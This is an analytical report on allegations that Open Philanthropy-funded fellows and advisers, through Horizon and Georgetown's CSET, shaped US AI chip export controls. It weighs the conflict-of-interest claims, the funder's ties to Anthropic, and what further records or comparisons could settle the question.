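The Washington Examiner reported on Horizon in 2025 in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, drawing partly on the fellows' profiles on Horizon's website. It counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

Two profiles mentioned export controls, the limits on selling advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. One fellow had done work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government. The article also reported that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had hosted a fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Banks's office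 did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped write the bill.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because fellows were working on policies in which their funder had a stake. Horizon replied that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum and that host organisations entirely direct fellows' work. A person close to Horizon said that fellows held a wide range of opinions on export controls, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

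The article is good evidence that fellows worked on a subject their funder's allies cared about. It doesn't show that they changed anyone's position, because a committee that already wanted tighter controls would have asked its fellow to help with them.

### Matheny, Buchanan and the Georgetown centre

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on two White House advisers, using records from a freedom-of-information request. Jason Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies AI, chips and other technologies that affect national security. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding.

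Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. During that time he used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on cybersecurity and AI. Buchanan helped develop the administration's AI policy, including its limits on chip exports to China.

Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked at the White House, but records show that the federal government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his White House work, which weakens one common version of the allegation. Open Philanthropy had, however, provided most of the funding for the centre he came from.

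The auditors found that agencies usually fill these posts through professional relationships, so it was not unusual either that Matheny recruited someone he knew. But this practice gives an advantage to people from well-funded institutions and makes it hard to tell whether someone outside the network would have done the job better.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had spent his career working to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe. He said he followed every legal and ethical rule and took orders only from Biden and his senior staff. He pointed out that Congress had passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that President Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that CSET's donors did not necessarily dictate the two men's opinions, because donors often support people who already agree with them.

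### The funder's ties to Anthropic

Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped to lead it for years, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He joined the company in January 2025. Joe Carlsmith moved there from Open Philanthropy that November and was unusually public about his reasons.

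| Date | Funder and Anthropic | Government |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy begins funding CSET | – |
| Early 2021 | Moskovitz invests in Anthropic | Matheny enters the White House |
| October 2022 | – | The Biden administration limits exports of AI chips to China |
| 2023 | Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gives Horizon $11.8 million | Biden signs the executive order on AI |
| 2025 | Moskovitz transfers his Anthropic stake to charity; Karnofsky and Carlsmith join the company | Anthropic urges the Trump administration to keep export controls |

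Open Philanthropy began funding CSET about two years before Anthropic existed, which counts against the suspicion that it created CSET to help the company. The investment could still have affected later grants.

In 2025, Moskovitz gave his Anthropic stake, which had reportedly grown to about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He could no longer profit personally from those shares, but his charity will have more money to give away if Anthropic does well. Because the charity also pays for work on AI policy, it still has a reason to disclose the holding.

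### How serious the conflicts were

Moskovitz and Karnofsky had the clearest conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy was funding people who might shape rules for AI companies while Moskovitz, one of its main donors, owned shares in such a company and Karnofsky, one of its leaders, was married to a founder. But these conflicts affected a charity's grants, and neither man was making a government decision.

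The financial link to an individual fellow is much less direct. A bill that raised Anthropic's value would make Moskovitz richer, and he might then give more to Horizon. But Horizon pays the fellow a fixed salary, so few fellows would have had much to gain. Outsiders could still reasonably worry about a Senate adviser on AI whose pay came largely from an investor in AI, so this was at least a perceived conflict of interest.

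The Senate's rule might have been stricter in practice, depending on what "primarily" means. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave $11.8 million, or 39 percent, which is less than half but far more than any other recorded funder gave. The true share could be larger, because millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from donors the filings need not name. Open Philanthropy was the main source of funding for the first group of fellows, so any who worked on AI in the Senate would have had a harder time satisfying the rule.

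Separately, Blumenthal's fellow would have had an actual conflict of interest if they still owned OpenAI shares while working on licences for AI developers. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked about recruits from AI companies, Zwetsloot replied, correctly, that former employees are sometimes quite critical of those companies, but the reply did not address share ownership.

Buchanan's tie was to Georgetown, where he could expect to return and where one donor funded nearly all of his centre's work. Someone in that position might hesitate to offend the donor, so it is fair to call this a perceived conflict of interest. The published records do not show that he owned shares in an AI company or that chip controls affected Georgetown's finances.

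### Whether export controls would have come anyway

Buchanan almost certainly influenced American policy, since that was his job. The news site Semafor called him one of the key architects of the chip controls. It is harder to tell whether the controls would have been different if Open Philanthropy had never funded CSET.

Some restrictions would probably have come anyway. The first Trump administration cut the Chinese company Huawei off from much American chip technology in 2019 and 2020. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended tighter controls on equipment for making advanced chips. Matheny was one of the commission's 15 members, so its advice was not wholly independent of him. In Congress, Banks's office worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, on letters criticising the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings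 with China. Many national security specialists with no interest in effective altruism wanted controls because they feared Chinese military use of AI.

The October 2022 rules limited chips by their performance, and a White House without specialists might have acted later or set a different limit. CSET had spent years studying chip supply chains with Open Philanthropy's money, and this work plausibly changed what officials knew and therefore what they did. If so, the funder gained influence mainly by paying for expertise, as think tank donors generally do.

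Matheny gave some direct evidence of this kind of influence after leaving government. The Washington Examiner's article on Horizon quoted him telling RAND staff in October 2023 that their analysis had "informed new export controls" and a coming executive action. Leaders sometimes exaggerate their organisation's importance to its own staff, but he was in a good position to know. RAND could have supplied this analysis without placing anyone in government.

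Anthropic's support for export controls in 2025 adds little to the case that the former officials secured the company a lasting advantage. Its letter came more than two years after the first controls. Those controls also helped OpenAI, Google and every other American developer competing with Chinese companies. Later in 2025, the Trump administration rescinded a broader Biden rule on chip exports that covered most of the world.

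The case therefore falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture, which requires that the accused party intended and helped cause a shift away from the public interest. Critics would first have to show that chip controls harm the public, and Republicans and Democrats who agree on little else have supported them.

### Whether anyone coordinated the placements

Nobody disputes that Horizon, its fellows and their hosts agree on placements. The serious allegation is that the funder also planned to get certain policies adopted. The public evidence for this is mainly a shared funder, shared former employers and similar concerns, which are weak signs of such a plan in so small a field.

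The people involved are closely connected. Zwetsloot and another senior Horizon manager came from CSET, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Tarun Chhabra, who later left the Biden White House for Anthropic, had also worked at CSET. But CSET hired many of the few people who specialised in AI and national security, so its former staff were bound to end up in government roles that needed that knowledge.

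No published document shows Open Philanthropy or Horizon telling a fellow what to work on, or an office promising to accept a particular candidate. Fellows can also choose among several offers, which makes a detailed plan harder to carry out. But a funder could follow a looser strategy without giving any instructions, by picking people who share its concerns and trusting them to act on those concerns. The 2021 call partly fits that description, and in it Open Philanthropy said it thought government policy would shape these technologies. Open Philanthropy was openly trying to affect who works in policy, so the call was not a politically neutral service.

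### Older fellowships and industry lobbyists

AAAS has run a scheme like Horizon's since 1973, sending scientists to Congress. It had 30 congressional fellows in 2019 alone, twice the 15 Horizon placements that the Washington Examiner counted over several years. But AAAS fellows cover all of science, so Horizon may well have supplied a larger share of the people working on AI.

The older schemes are no longer fully separate from Horizon either. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, another summary of grant records, lists $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. A study that used the older schemes as a comparison group should exclude any fellows Horizon paid for.

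Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro, or about 24 times what Open Philanthropy spent on that year's fellows. Much of the companies' lobbying concerned other subjects, such as tax and competition law. A fellowship probably buys more access per dollar than lobbying does, because a fellow works in the office, sees drafts and may write them, while a lobbyist has to ask for a meeting. But unlike a lobbyist, who takes orders from a client, a fellow takes orders from the office.

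### Records that could change the verdict

Several documents would test the allegations better than another list of connections.

| Record | Who has it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements for borrowed staff | The agency and the lender | The goals of each assignment and who paid for it |
| Reports on outside-paid Senate fellows | The Senate's Office of Public Records | The source and amount of each fellow's pay |
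| Grant agreements with Horizon and CSET | The funder and the recipient | Whether money depended on a post or a policy |
| Buchanan's ethics paperwork | The White House's ethics files | Whether officials considered the donor's stake in Anthropic |
| Drafts of the GAIN AI Act | Banks's office | What, if anything, the fellow changed |
| Messages about bills between fellows and Horizon or its donors | The people who sent them | Whether anyone gave fellows instructions |

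The Senate reports should be the easiest to get. Offices must file them when a fellow arrives, every quarter and when the fellow leaves, according to a Senate Ethics Committee guide (2021). A grant condition tied to a particular appointment, or a message telling a fellow to promote a bill, would turn a weak case for coordination into a strong one. If a thorough search of the grant agreements and messages found no such evidence, the allegation of a hidden plan would be much weaker.

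Even without private messages, researchers could test for influence by comparing offices that hosted a Horizon fellow with offices that wanted one but didn't get one. The second group exists because most fellows receive several offers. Researchers could compare the AI bills each group sponsored before and after the fellows arrived. This would be fairer than comparing hosts with the rest of Congress, since both groups were interested in AI.

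With so few offices, a difference between the groups could be due to chance. Suppose 8 of 15 host offices (53 percent) later sponsored a bill on export controls, compared with 9 of 30 offices (30 percent) whose offers fellows had turned down. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the hosts' favour about 12 percent of the time. Fellows may also choose offices that are already planning such a bill. Horizon could help by giving researchers, in confidence, each fellow's offers and order of preference, so they could compare offices the fellow had liked about equally.
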